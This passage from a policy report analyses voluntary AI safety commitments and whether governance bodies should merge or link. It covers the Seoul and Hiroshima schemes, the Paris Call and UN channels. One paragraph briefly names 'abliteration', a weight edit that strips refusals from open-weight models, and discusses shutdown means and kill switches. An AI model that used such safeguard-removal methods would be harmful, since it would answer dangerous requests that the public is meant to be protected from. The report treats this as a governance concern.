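The evidence so far favours a narrower version of the first account. A later pledge seems to change behaviour when it adds a new duty that outsiders can observe and sets a date for it. There is no comparable evidence that promising the same red-teaming a second time leads to more red-teaming.

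### A comparison that would settle the question

A researcher would measure the effect of a second pledge by scoring the same practice before and after it, both at companies that signed and at similar companies that didn't. The estimated effect is the change among signatories minus the change among the others. The subtraction removes the effects of events that influenced both groups equally, such as a new law or a frightening incident.

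The lists of signatories and METR's count of frameworks allow a rough check of the Seoul commitments. All the companies in this table had signed the White House commitments. The table leaves out Nvidia, which joined the Seoul commitments late.

| White House signatories | Had a framework before Seoul | Had one by March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine that signed at Seoul | 3 | 7 |
| Six that never signed the Seoul commitments | 0 | 0 |

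The share with a framework rose by 44 percentage points among the Seoul signatories and not at all among the six others. This difference may overstate Seoul's effect, because most of the others (Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) weren't trying to build the most capable general-purpose models and so had little reason to write a framework with or without Seoul. The table also can't show what happens when a company merely repeats a promise, because the duty it covers was new at Seoul.

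No published study appears to have compared signatories with non-signatories both before and after the pledges. Wang and colleagues have no scores from before the pledges and none for companies that never signed. The Future of Life Institute comes closer, since it grades companies repeatedly and includes two that didn't sign at Seoul, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. Alibaba Cloud scored higher overall than xAI and Mistral, which did sign. But two companies are too few for a comparison group, and both operate under Chinese regulation. Three of the institute's ten indicators on information sharing give credit for signing the Seoul commitments, signing the EU code and filing a Hiroshima report. Anyone using its overall grades to test whether signing improves conduct would have to remove those three first, because companies earn points on them just by signing or filing.

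Wang and colleagues have released their scores, reasons and sources, so somebody could apply their 30 items to archived company documents from early 2024 and to documents from 2025. Comparing the results would show whether the nine Seoul signatories improved more than the six other companies on the tasks that the Seoul commitments repeated. This would take fairly little work, but companies might have started publishing more about practices they already had, which would also raise their scores.

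Microsoft and Amazon are a better comparison group for the December deadlines. They did not sign the September accord, but both are frontier developers in the same industry body as four of the six signatories. A funder could pay someone to record the safety teams, external auditors and board reviews at all eight companies before 31 December, and to check again in February. Microsoft and Amazon might copy the signatories, which would hide some of the effect. But without a record from before the deadline, nobody will be able to tell which auditors the companies hired because of the pledge.

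## Choosing between a central body and a linked network

Most proposals for coordinating AI initiatives involve a choice between giving a task to one body and linking the bodies that already do it. For example, the Midas Project, METR and the Future of Life Institute have all reviewed the safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul. One official reviewer could do this work once and give companies a single set of grades to respond to. But if it graded badly, there might be no other grades to compare with its own.

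### Regime complexes and orchestration

Political scientists describe the present arrangement as a regime complex. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) used the term for a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern one subject, with no hierarchy among them. Its example was the ownership of seeds and plant genes, which came under five sets of international rules. A treaty on plant varieties and a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement protected the companies that bred or engineered new plants. The UN's biodiversity convention promoted sharing the profits. The UN's food agency and a network of crop research centres had rules of their own. When these rules conflicted, governments had no higher rule to appeal to.

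Raustiala and Victor expected regime complexes to develop in four ways, and the voluntary AI schemes show signs of each:

- Old rules shape new ones. The drafters of the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments reused the White House text.
- Participants look for the forum that suits them best, as Meta may have done when it signed at Seoul but declined the EU code.
- Inconsistencies appear where institutions meet, so negotiators add clauses to keep them apart. The OECD's warning that a Hiroshima report doesn't amount to compliance with anything else has this effect.
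- Negotiators agree on broad wording and leave the details for later. The G7 wrote "appropriate" throughout its code, and the OECD then had to turn the code into questions.

The comparison is limited because the rules on plants came mostly from treaties, which could place conflicting legal duties on a government. A company in two voluntary schemes faces extra work at worst, and it can leave either one. Overlap between voluntary schemes therefore does less damage, but the schemes also have less control over their members.

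An intergovernmental body can bring some order to a regime complex through orchestration, reaching its goals by enlisting and supporting voluntary bodies it can't command. In *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (2010) and a companion paper, Abbott and Snidal give the example of the Global Reporting Initiative, which sets standards for companies' social and environmental reports. The UN Environment Programme essentially co-founded it with CERES, an environmental group. Companies and non-profits now govern the initiative, and the UN agency has only a supporting role.

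Orchestration can include convening companies, building up weak private bodies, negotiating targets and rewarding those who meet them. Abbott and Snidal thought governments and intergovernmental bodies did far too little of this. The White House apparently offered no targets, support or rewards when it left Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards.

### The case for one body

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) give the fullest comparison of the two designs for AI in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, drawing on the history of trade, environmental and security agreements. They expanded it later that year in *Fragmentation and the Future*, which applies the same trade-offs to the possible development of high-level machine intelligence. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree. For example, trade is highly centralised under the WTO, while hundreds of separate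 agreements cover the environment.

One advantage of a central body is authority. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, even though these are potent greenhouse gases. No environmental body had the authority to resolve the conflict between ozone and climate goals, and states took almost three decades to amend the protocol. Centralisation has worked at the WTO, though not necessarily in the public interest. The WTO has so much authority that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaching its rules.

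The argument that a central body would have more authority is weak for voluntary bodies. States gave the WTO its power, and Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that such institutions may just have reflected American power. Two voluntary bodies that merge still can't compel anyone. The merged body might have somewhat more influence, because expulsion from the only body would hurt a member more than expulsion from one of several.

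Efficiency is a better argument for a central body. Separate bodies each pay for a secretariat and compete for the same scarce technical experts, and anyone who wants a say has to attend all their meetings. Cihon and colleagues warn that this may exclude many civil society groups. The same applies to voluntary schemes. Microsoft can send people to the Partnership on AI (PAI), the Frontier Model Forum, an OECD task force and every summit, while a rights group with one policy officer has to choose among them.

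A central body could also reduce forum shopping, in which participants move an issue to whichever venue favours them. Rich countries moved intellectual property from a UN trade body to a specialised UN agency and then to the WTO, despite protests from developing countries. But weaker parties can do this too. Campaigners against landmines left a stalled negotiation and got their ban through a separate treaty. A common minimum standard might prevent harmful forum shopping without a merger, since a company gains little by moving between schemes with the same requirements. Faveri and colleagues recommend consistent rules partly for this reason.

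### What centralising costs

Large negotiations are slow. In 1947, after eight months of talks, 19 countries agreed to cut tariffs by 26%. The round that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to achieve a 38% cut. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Cihon and colleagues point out that the leading developers of a technology can establish their own practices as the norm in that time.

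Voluntary bodies start much faster. Four companies announced the Forum within a week of the White House commitments. But difficult agreements still take time, and the Forum's six members needed about a year to agree on terms for sharing information. A body with more than a hundred members would probably need much longer, and might not succeed.

Central institutions can also be brittle. Lobbyists need to win over only one organisation, and a public failure can discredit the next attempt. An institution that survives without achieving much may be worse, because it can block better efforts. Having many bodies only partly protects against lobbying, since the most powerful companies can afford to lobby all of them. But Abbott and Snidal note that when companies gain control of a scheme that judges them, competing schemes have a strong incentive to expose this. If the planned Standards Authority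 made its tests too easy, outsiders would need a rival set of tests to prove it.

A central body can be less brittle if it has rules that expire unless members renew them, regular renegotiation, or modules that members can change one at a time. These precautions take little effort and would suit any AI standard, because the models change so quickly.

The hardest trade-off is between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement weakened its legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The United States left anyway under President Trump, and the other parties kept the weaker text.

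A single global body for AI would face this choice too. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, scored 15 international AI institutions and instruments on whom they admit and what they emphasise. Those that select members by shared values, such as the Hiroshima process, concentrate on rights and safety, while those open to every state give more weight to development and national sovereignty. China's proposed organisation, which Premier Li Qiang announced in July 2025, would admit any sovereign state. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the team scored the Chinese proposal on its stated design. Still, if the division they found is real, an attempt to create one central body could easily produce two.

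### The case for a linked network

In February 2025, the Forum for Cooperation on AI made the opposite case in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025), which called consolidation premature and recommended expanding the existing "network of networks". The paper argued that AI changes too quickly, and raises too many different issues, for any one institution to manage. In a network, other bodies can keep working when one stalls, and several can try different approaches at once.

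Their main example is the G7. In 2016 Japan proposed a study of AI to the group's digital ministers, who passed the work to the OECD. That work led to the OECD AI Principles, which the G20 then used. The Hiroshima code spread in a similar way, gaining the support of 49 governments outside the G7 before the OECD built a questionnaire around it. A small group of similar countries could agree quickly, and larger organisations had the staff and membership to take the work further.

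The network has also kept working after losing one of its parts. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, and the Hiroshima reporting framework still opened the next month as planned. If the whole system had depended on the order, companies would have had nowhere to report.

Kerry and colleagues compare this arrangement to the internet, where data can take another route if a connection fails. The comparison is helpful, but it also supports some centralisation. Traffic can take many routes because every computer uses the same system of addresses, which a single non-profit, ICANN, coordinates. If several organisations gave out the same addresses independently, messages would go to the wrong place. AI governance has many institutions, but they have no comparable common system and don't even share a definition of a frontier model.

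Links also cost money to maintain. Kerry and colleagues cite Metcalfe's law, under which the benefits of a network grow with the square of the number of connection points. The number of possible links grows in much the same way, since *n* organisations can have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 of them. Ten organisations could therefore have 45 links, each needing someone to keep it up to date. If one of the ten acted as a hub for the rest, they would need only nine, so a linked network is cheaper to maintain when it is partly centralised.

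The evidence doesn't fully justify the report's optimism about experiments. The report describes overlapping efforts as natural experiments, some of which will succeed and others fail. But somebody has to compare the results, and Abbott and Snidal found that voluntary regulation of labour and environmental standards was seriously weakened by the lack of a central agency to do this. AI has the same problem, since nobody appears to have published a proper comparison of companies that signed pledges with those that didn't.

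The people making this case also have a stake in it. Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, and Facebook, Google and Microsoft are donor members of the Centre for European Policy Studies, the other institution behind the report. According to Brookings, officials from Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, the UK and the US take part in the forum's dialogues. All of them already have good access to the network's main hubs. A government or rights group without that access may see less benefit in adding more hubs.

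Research suggests that the existing network is weak. Guey and colleagues report that a study by Geith and others examined more than a hundred institutions and found them concentrated in Europe, with little division of labour. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a paradox of many frameworks and few active participants. He also finds that states keep the decisive say even in forums that include companies and civil society, so voluntary bodies can't repair the network by themselves.

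Cihon and colleagues suggest three questions for judging whether a fragmented system is organising itself. Applied to the voluntary AI schemes, they give mixed results:

- **Do the schemes contradict one another?** Rarely, although this is partly because their wording is so vague.
- **Do they take steps to work together?** They cite one another often, and the OECD has added questions about other schemes' promises. But they seldom accept evidence prepared for one another.
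- **Do they fill gaps without being told to?** Sometimes. The Forum created a channel for confidential warnings, but developers outside it still have no reliable way to receive them.

A weak network can be strengthened without becoming a single institution. Abbott, in *Strengthening the transnational regime complex for climate change*, recommends that leading organisations build stronger links, support weaker institutions and encourage new ones where there are gaps. Tanner and colleagues likewise think that well-connected instruments can form a coherent system without becoming identical, which is the idea behind Anchors and Hooks. Linking initiatives is more realistic than merging them all, but "more links" is too general to guide a funder, so it helps to look at what one particular merger would do.

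### Merging the Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum

The Forum and PAI appear to be good candidates for a merger. Both are American non-profits that publish guidance on AI agents. All of the Forum's members except Anthropic already belong to PAI, so a merger would add only one organisation to PAI's membership.

The five shared companies would save some time and money by paying one fee, attending one set of meetings and appointing at most one director each. The savings would be small for companies of their size, but might matter more to the technical staff who would otherwise review two drafts on the same subject.

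A merger could also improve the guidance. Abbott and Snidal argue that schemes run jointly by companies and non-profits combine practical knowledge with independence, and that neither group has both on its own. Civil liberties groups would see the Forum's advice on safety frameworks before publication and could object to it. Better guidance is the strongest reason to merge, but the Forum could get most of the benefit by sending its drafts to PAI's partners for comment.

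The merged body would have no new power over its members. It would still depend on fees and goodwill, and a company that disliked a decision could leave. It also couldn't prevent forum shopping while the Hiroshima framework, the planned Standards Authority and the summit pledges remained available.

The membership rules would cause the most trouble. If the merged body kept the Forum's entry conditions, more than 130 of PAI's partners would have to leave, including every university and rights group. If it dropped those conditions, the Forum's members could no longer be sure that every other member had accepted the same safety requirements.

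The Forum's six members would also share far fewer confidential warnings with a merged body that included broadcasters, UN agencies and a government safety institute. That body could restrict the warnings to a closed committee of frontier developers, but the committee would essentially recreate the Forum.

Some critics of the companies would probably leave too. Access Now resigned from PAI when companies held half of the board seats, and rights groups that stayed might not want to join a body that is also the industry's trade association. Combining PAI and the Forum would also be harder because only PAI is a charity. Foundations that support PAI might hesitate to fund a body that could lobby freely, while companies might not want a charity's limits on lobbying.

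Trying to unite opposing groups in one body can lead to more bodies, as happened in the clothing industry. The Fair Labor Association brought companies and campaigners into one scheme for factory conditions. According to Abbott and Snidal, the more aggressive unions and campaign groups left to create the Worker Rights Consortium, and the more conservative companies formed a third scheme of their own.

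A careful design might prevent such a split. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable timber, gives environmental, social and economic interests separate chambers, each divided between richer and poorer countries. An AI body could do the same, so that companies couldn't outvote civil society. But this would require long negotiations, and two organisations with a good working link could already provide most of what the new body would offer. A joint project on AI agents, with one draft and reviewers from both organisations, would be a much easier way to test whether they can work together.

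### A decision procedure by task

The PAI and Forum example suggests choosing a design for each task, because the same organisations may need a single set of definitions but separate channels for warnings. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) take a similar approach, grouping eight functions, including research, setting standards and monitoring compliance, into four possible institutions. They leave open whether these institutions should be new, and accept that the functions could be divided differently.

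For any proposed merger or link, a funder or policymaker can ask these questions in order:

1. **What exactly is the task?** "Coordinating AI safety" is too broad. "Deciding which events count as AI incidents" is specific enough.
2. **Would two different answers stop people from understanding or using each other's work?** If so, the task needs one authoritative answer.
3. **Would a mistake be hard to notice if only one body did the work?** If so, it needs several independent attempts, and someone to compare them.
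4. **Does one body already have something that another needs?** If so, build a link.
5. **If none of these applies**, leave the bodies alone and spend the money elsewhere.

| Task | Best arrangement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Defining a frontier model | One answer | Schemes can't compare their coverage if they count different models |
| Naming and sorting incidents | One answer | Separate databases can't combine their cases otherwise |
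| Developing evaluation methods | Several attempts | Any one test may miss a danger or become too easy |
| Criticising and grading companies | Several attempts | Companies could influence a single critic |
| Warning developers about flaws | A link | The Forum has warnings that outsiders need |
| Reporting on company practices | A link | Several schemes can use the same evidence |

Each question can have one authoritative answer without one organisation handling them all. For example, the OECD could keep the list of incident categories while governments decide which categories companies must report. California and the EU could then keep their different thresholds for deaths and damage, and researchers could still combine their figures. The OECD's common incident form is a reasonable starting point.

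Someone also needs the standing to give the answer. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book by Maas, objects that his frequent references to what "we" should do hide the differences between states, international institutions and technology companies. The same objection applies to calls for a shared definition of a frontier model. If the Forum wrote the definition, its six members would decide who counts as their peer. It would be better for the OECD or the international network of government institutes to write it, with technical advice from companies. The definition should expire after a year or so unless that body renews it, since a fixed computing threshold soon becomes outdated.

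Some duplication in evaluation methods and criticism is worth funding. If two laboratories test the same model in different ways and reach the same result, that is better evidence than either test alone. They need to describe their results in a common format so that others can compare them. A funder should also check that the groups are independent, because two groups that rely on the same company for money and access could easily make the same mistake.

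Intolerable-risk thresholds are the hardest case because they meet the tests for both a central body and a linked network. If every company sets its own, one may release a model that another would hold back. But a mistake by a single body that sets them all would affect everyone, and the companies have a strong interest in a lenient result. A sensible compromise would be for a body the companies don't control to set a common minimum, with companies free to adopt stricter thresholds. Outside groups should keep publishing their own assessments of whether the minimum is strict enough.

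A link should specify what one body sends, when it sends it and what the other does with it. The Forum's founders promised in 2023 to look for ways to collaborate with PAI, but they specified none of these things. For example, the Forum could commit to sending PAI each draft on AI agents six weeks before publication and to publishing its replies to PAI's comments. The two bodies aren't ready to merge if they can't agree on a commitment this limited.

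## Linking voluntary bodies to the G7, the OECD and the United Nations

Two voluntary bodies can link their work whenever both agree to. Linking them to intergovernmental bodies is harder because companies and civil society groups have no vote in the G7, the OECD or the United Nations, and none of the three can give orders to a voluntary body. Governments have tried passing work from one intergovernmental body to another, merging two of them, inviting outsiders to join groups of supporters, signing a declaration alongside companies, and letting companies into UN meetings. Some of these links give voluntary bodies work to do, but others do little more than invite them to take part.

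### Delegated monitoring by the OECD

The G7 has no permanent staff, so it had nobody to check who was following the Hiroshima code when it published the code on 30 October 2023. At a meeting in Trento on 15 March 2024, G7 ministers gave this job to the OECD. They wanted "appropriate tools and mechanisms for monitoring the application of the Code of Conduct", according to the text that CAIDP reproduces. G7 leaders backed the plan in June, and ministers discussed the results of the OECD's pilot in October. The reporting framework opened in February 2025, almost 11 months after the request and 15 months after the code was published.

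In this arrangement, the G7 supplies the text and the political weight, and the OECD supplies the staff and the website. It is only partly orchestration, because the G7 enlisted another intergovernmental body. But it has produced more than most links between AI initiatives, with 60 reports published by the end of November 2026. It also allows for corrections, as when G7 ministers asked the OECD in December 2025 to make the reports easier to understand, and the OECD launched a version with tick-boxes in May 2026.

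The weakness of the OECD's monitoring system is that it publishes companies' own accounts of what they do, whereas monitoring normally means finding out whether people do what they promised. The OECD may have had little choice, since the ministers' request covered only organisations that had committed to the code voluntarily, and a stricter system might have attracted very few of them. CAIDP, a US-based group that campaigns for digital rights, told the G7 in June 2025 that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". It wanted governments to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law.

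The arrangement also depends on whichever country holds the G7 presidency. Italy asked for the framework, and Canada and France kept it going. The presidency passes to the United States in 2027. The OECD could probably run the website without much attention from the G7, but only the G7 can update the code. The code dates from 2023, and the OECD has already had to add questions about AI agents to the questionnaire based on it.

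Companies can file reports, and some advised on the questions, but voluntary bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum and the Partnership on AI (PAI) have no formal role in the scheme and don't help run it. The G7 could change this quite easily by asking the OECD to accept outside groups' comments on published reports. These comments would help the OECD notice when a company's conduct doesn't match its report, and groups such as the Midas Project already look for such mismatches.

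### Merging the Global Partnership on AI into the OECD

The Global Partnership on AI merged with the OECD in July 2024. At a June 2025 panel, OECD economist Lucia Russo called the merger a major milestone (Digital Watch, *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the Discussion*, 2025). By then the partnership had 44 members, including six countries outside the OECD, among them Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore.

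This merger was much easier than one between PAI and the Forum would be. The OECD had hosted the partnership's secretariat since 2020, both bodies worked from the OECD AI Principles, and both had governments as members. The merger is therefore weak evidence that voluntary bodies could merge.

The merger's most practical benefit for companies is that those in the partnership's member countries, such as India and Senegal, are eligible to file Hiroshima reports.

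Russo presented the merger as a way to reach beyond the OECD's members, and she expected the geographic scope to grow. But only six of the 44 countries, or 14%, are from outside the OECD. Abhishek Singh, an Indian official on the same panel, said that a few companies in a few countries hold the real power over AI. He wanted countries of the Global South to take part in making decisions, and said that the framework for the new partnership had the same aim. It is hard to tell from outside whether India has more influence in the merged body than it had before the merger.

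Only governments can be members, so PAI and the Forum can't join. They can still influence the OECD through the outside experts it consults, but this gives individuals influence without giving their organisations a role.

Melinda Claybaugh of Meta, also on the panel, argued for connecting existing frameworks instead of writing more principles. She suggested building policy toolkits and libraries of evaluations and benchmarks, and continuing the international scientific discussion. These are sensible priorities, and the OECD works on at least the first two. But Meta has made little use of the existing connections and has never filed a Hiroshima report.

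### The Friends Group and the Partners' Community

Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in May 2024 for governments outside the G7 that support the process. A second circle, the Partners' Community, followed on 28 February 2025 for companies, civil society groups and international organisations. Both have grown since. The early count of the Friends Group in the table comes from Kerry and colleagues, and the other figures come from CAIDP:

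| | At launch or soon after | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Friends Group | 49 governments outside the G7 at an early count | 66 countries and regions |
| Partners' Community | 16 organisations | 38 organisations |

The two totals for the Friends Group may not be strictly comparable, because the later one may include the G7 states themselves.

The Partners' Community is the only part of the Hiroshima process that voluntary bodies can join in their own right. CAIDP, one of its first civil society members, names 32 of the 38 partners, including the World Bank, the UN Development Programme and SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk. The list includes five of the Forum's six members, all except Meta, but not the Forum itself or PAI. Their absence is surprising because both describe connecting different groups as part of their work, though either may be among the six partners that CAIDP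 doesn't name.

Joining seems to bring meetings and recognition more than duties. The Friends Group has met in person twice, both times in Tokyo. The first meeting included visits to the electronics company NEC and a national research institute. The group adopted its Action Plan 2026 at the second meeting, on 15 and 16 March 2026. An organisation should check before joining whether the plan gives partners specific tasks and dates, since a partner without a task has little more influence than an informed outsider.

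The circle could still be useful if it drew in organisations that would not otherwise report, but the lists offer little evidence that it does. CAIDP names 17 organisations in the first wave of Hiroshima reports, and it also names 12 of them as partners. But at least one of the 12, Anthropic, joined the Partners' Community six months after its report came out, so the process may be signing up organisations that were already taking part.

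The case for the Friends Group is stronger for governments. In *Diverging paths to AI governance*, Callegari and Alaamer describe it as a flexible route for countries that are still building their AI institutions and want to follow shared principles before they pass laws. They cite a 2025 dialogue in Kuala Lumpur, where participants discussed how the Hiroshima process supports the Responsible AI Roadmap of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Callegari and Alaamer work for the World Economic Forum, which hosted the dialogue and belongs to the Partners' Community. They don't give an example of a country that changed a policy after joining, which would be the best evidence for their argument.

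The reporting rules also make the Hiroshima process less inclusive. Vietnam's government supports the process, but Bogen and colleagues found that Vietnamese companies couldn't file reports. Vietnam and the other countries in this position have joined the Friends Group, but their companies can't show that they follow the code the group is based on. The OECD could fix this by accepting reports from companies in any Friends Group country, which would do more for inclusiveness than another meeting in Tokyo.

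### The Paris Call

Companies have more standing in the Paris Call than in any of the other links, because they signed the same text as heads of government. The text that the Dutch government published contains three commitments:

1. **A common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks.** It is to build on existing frameworks and use common technical standards. Signatories will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository for material such as test results and red-teaming methods.
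2. **Responsibility for everyone involved, according to their role.** Signatories promise to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and will build ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use.
3. **Sharing information and early warnings.** Signatories want rapid alerts and a common way to classify incidents. Governments promise safe, confidential channels for whistleblowers.

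The signatories present this as a continuation of earlier work, citing the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments, a G7 meeting on AI at Evian, a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026 and a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". They also want the international network of government institutes to help make evaluation results easier to compare.

The "Call for Control" is probably the appeal covered in Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, in which leaders from more than 20 countries called on 21 September for stronger human supervision of the most advanced systems. France didn't sign that appeal. If it is the same text, the declaration France hosted seven weeks later cites it as groundwork.

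Earlier texts already cover much of what developers promised in Paris.

| Paris Call promise | Nearest earlier promise | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose capabilities, limits and known risks | Hiroshima action 3 | Very little |
| Support independent evaluation "where appropriate" | Seoul duty to explain any outside involvement | A mild promise to support it |
| Build ways to shut models down | Seoul promise to stop if a risk stays too high | The technical means to carry out that decision |
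| Publish evaluation findings in a standard format | Hiroshima public reports | The format and the shared repository |
| Share alerts about serious incidents | Hiroshima action 4 and the Forum's agreement | A channel that includes governments |
| Protect whistleblowers | None in the Hiroshima code or Seoul text | The whole promise, which falls on governments |

At least four of the companies on the Canadian list, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI, also filed a Hiroshima report in 2026. The Paris Call's disclosure promise duplicates that work for them, since no provision lets a Hiroshima report count towards it. Such a provision would be easy to add. The Paris signatories promised to publish in a standard format but haven't chosen one, and the OECD, which has already added questions about the New Delhi commitments to its questionnaire, could add some about the Paris Call.

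The shutdown promise is probably the most valuable addition. A company can decide in its safety framework to stop using a model but have no quick way to do so, particularly when hundreds of copies are running inside the company. The promise applies only to operations within a developer's control, so it doesn't cover open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The signatories also acknowledge that people can strip the safeguards out of such models. One technique for this is "abliteration", which edits a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. The signatories want to address this danger while preserving the benefits of open models, but they don't explain how.

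Signatories have promised only to consider a warning system. They "recognize the value" of sharing timely information on serious incidents, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The three Forum members that signed in Paris could propose opening the Forum's confidential channel to the other signatory companies for urgent warnings, which wouldn't require a new institution.

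### Who has signed, and when

The number of signatories has changed several times, so any figure needs a date. In a video message to a UN summit on 23 November, Macron gave a higher count than either published list, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Where the count comes from | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November | Canadian list | Six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway | Ten: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia |
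| 10 November | Dutch list | Nine: the same six plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom | Nine: the same companies without Sakana AI |
| 23 November | Macron's statement | 18 heads of state or government | 11 "AI leaders" |

The Prime Minister of Canada also listed four civil society supporters: SaferAI, Ifri (a French foreign policy institute), AI Safety Connect and LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's research organisation. The Dutch list does not include them, and neither list includes PAI or the Forum.

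Even the wording varies between official copies. The Dutch text and the French presidency's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), list "verification" among the areas that urgently need results. The Canadian text lists only transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The difference may be a clerical error from the day of the announcement, but the signatories need to be clear about verification more than any other subject.

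### Criticism of the Paris Call

The French safety group CeSIA responded that the Paris Call is too weak, as Stanciuc reported the next day. Like the Seoul commitments, the declaration sets no shared limits on risk. It also has no deadlines. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, added that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the declaration's commitments, or how effective they would be without the United States and China.

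The criticism is largely correct, but the second commitment does cover compliance with standards that national authorities set, under those authorities' oversight. A signatory government that passes a law could therefore hold a company to its Paris commitment, and the company could hardly object to the principle. Until a government passes such a law, the commitment adds nothing to the company's existing duty to obey the law.

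The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which CeSIA helped to launch, proposes a more ambitious link. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which AI risks to prohibit and how to enforce the prohibition. The agreement would "build upon and enforce" companies' voluntary commitments, so a promise such as the Seoul threshold could become the first draft of an international rule. This would solve the problem of enforcement, but less than four weeks before the deadline, governments had got no further than a UN appeal to begin discussions on a broader framework. The red lines would also need agreement from the countries that didn't sign in Paris.

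US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. At the February 2025 Paris summit, the US and the UK had refused to sign the final statement. RUSI reported that the UK complained the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance". The UK's presence on the Dutch list suggests that such refusals needn't be permanent, though its government may simply have found the new text easier to accept.

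To put pressure on the companies that stayed out, Macron argued in November that agreeing to the Paris principles should be a condition of access to markets. Google and Meta would find the loss of customers in several large economies harder to ignore than a declaration. The condition would also mean that the scheme was no longer voluntary. The declaration doesn't contain this condition, and Macron would first have to persuade the other governments to adopt it.

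### United Nations channels

The UN now has two permanent channels for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that the panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from and the dialogue gives each of them a voice, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

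The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments, technology companies, academics, civil society groups and technical experts attended, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports. The Panel presented a preliminary report on the opening day and warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities.

Attendance was the session's clearest achievement. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That is more countries than belong to the Friends Group, and more than twice as many as belong to the Global Partnership on AI. Guterres had hoped the session would turn wide participation into concrete action, but it doesn't appear to have produced any binding commitments for governments or companies.

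Companies and voluntary bodies can speak at the Dialogue, but this doesn't give them a vote or a task. It is still useful for a rights group that can't get into the Forum or afford to attend every summit. The Panel's work gives them a better way to contribute. In November the Panel published a brief on the value of countries testing AI in their own languages, since models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many of them. The network of government institutes has already run joint tests in different languages, and companies promised in New Delhi to evaluate their models in more languages. A foundation could pay researchers in countries without an AI institute or a large developer to test models with the network's methods and send the results to the Panel.

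In 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended a standards exchange that would have given voluntary bodies a clearer job. Standards organisations, companies, civil society groups and scientists would have kept a common register of definitions and standards and looked for gaps. This register would have come close to providing the shared definitions and up-to-date crosswalks that AI schemes still lack. But it would have helped only if schemes used its definitions, and the exchange would have had no power to make them do so.

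### The call for a global framework

On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres used it to call for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He listed six elements:

- safety measures that countries have in common;
- similar methods for testing models;
- well-defined standards and safeguards;
- a minimum level of transparency;
- independent checks on the most advanced models;
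- help for countries that couldn't otherwise carry all this out.

Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that António Guterres urged countries to develop the framework within a year. The formal call from Bridgetown was only for member states to "begin discussions" on one, which is a much smaller step. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to hold governments to the deadline.

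Most of the six elements already exist in voluntary form. The network is working on common testing methods, the Hiroshima questionnaire provides basic transparency, and the Paris signatories have promised to support outside evaluation. Independent oversight of developers in every country would be the new element. But Guterres's list includes no role for a voluntary body and leaves unclear whether a company's existing reports would count under the new framework. If negotiators don't address these gaps, the framework could add another set of forms for companies that already fill in several.

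Guterres also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another. This goes further than California's law, which doesn't cover near misses. The Forum's members hold much of the relevant information, and a UN body could publish anonymised summaries of it, as NASA does with pilots' close calls. The Forum would have to agree, because the UN cannot compel it.

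Barbados wanted stronger terms than those in the Paris Call. When asked, its prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that a developer should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in her country, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access in an emergency. She thought this should be a condition of sale. The Paris Call leaves control of the switch to the developer, a difference that could matter a great deal to a small country whose hospitals or banks depend on a foreign model.

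The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity mostly urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips, and Guterres has separately proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. A funder interested in these ideas should compare them with the training and model sharing that China offers, since a small government may not have enough trained staff to use both.

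### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

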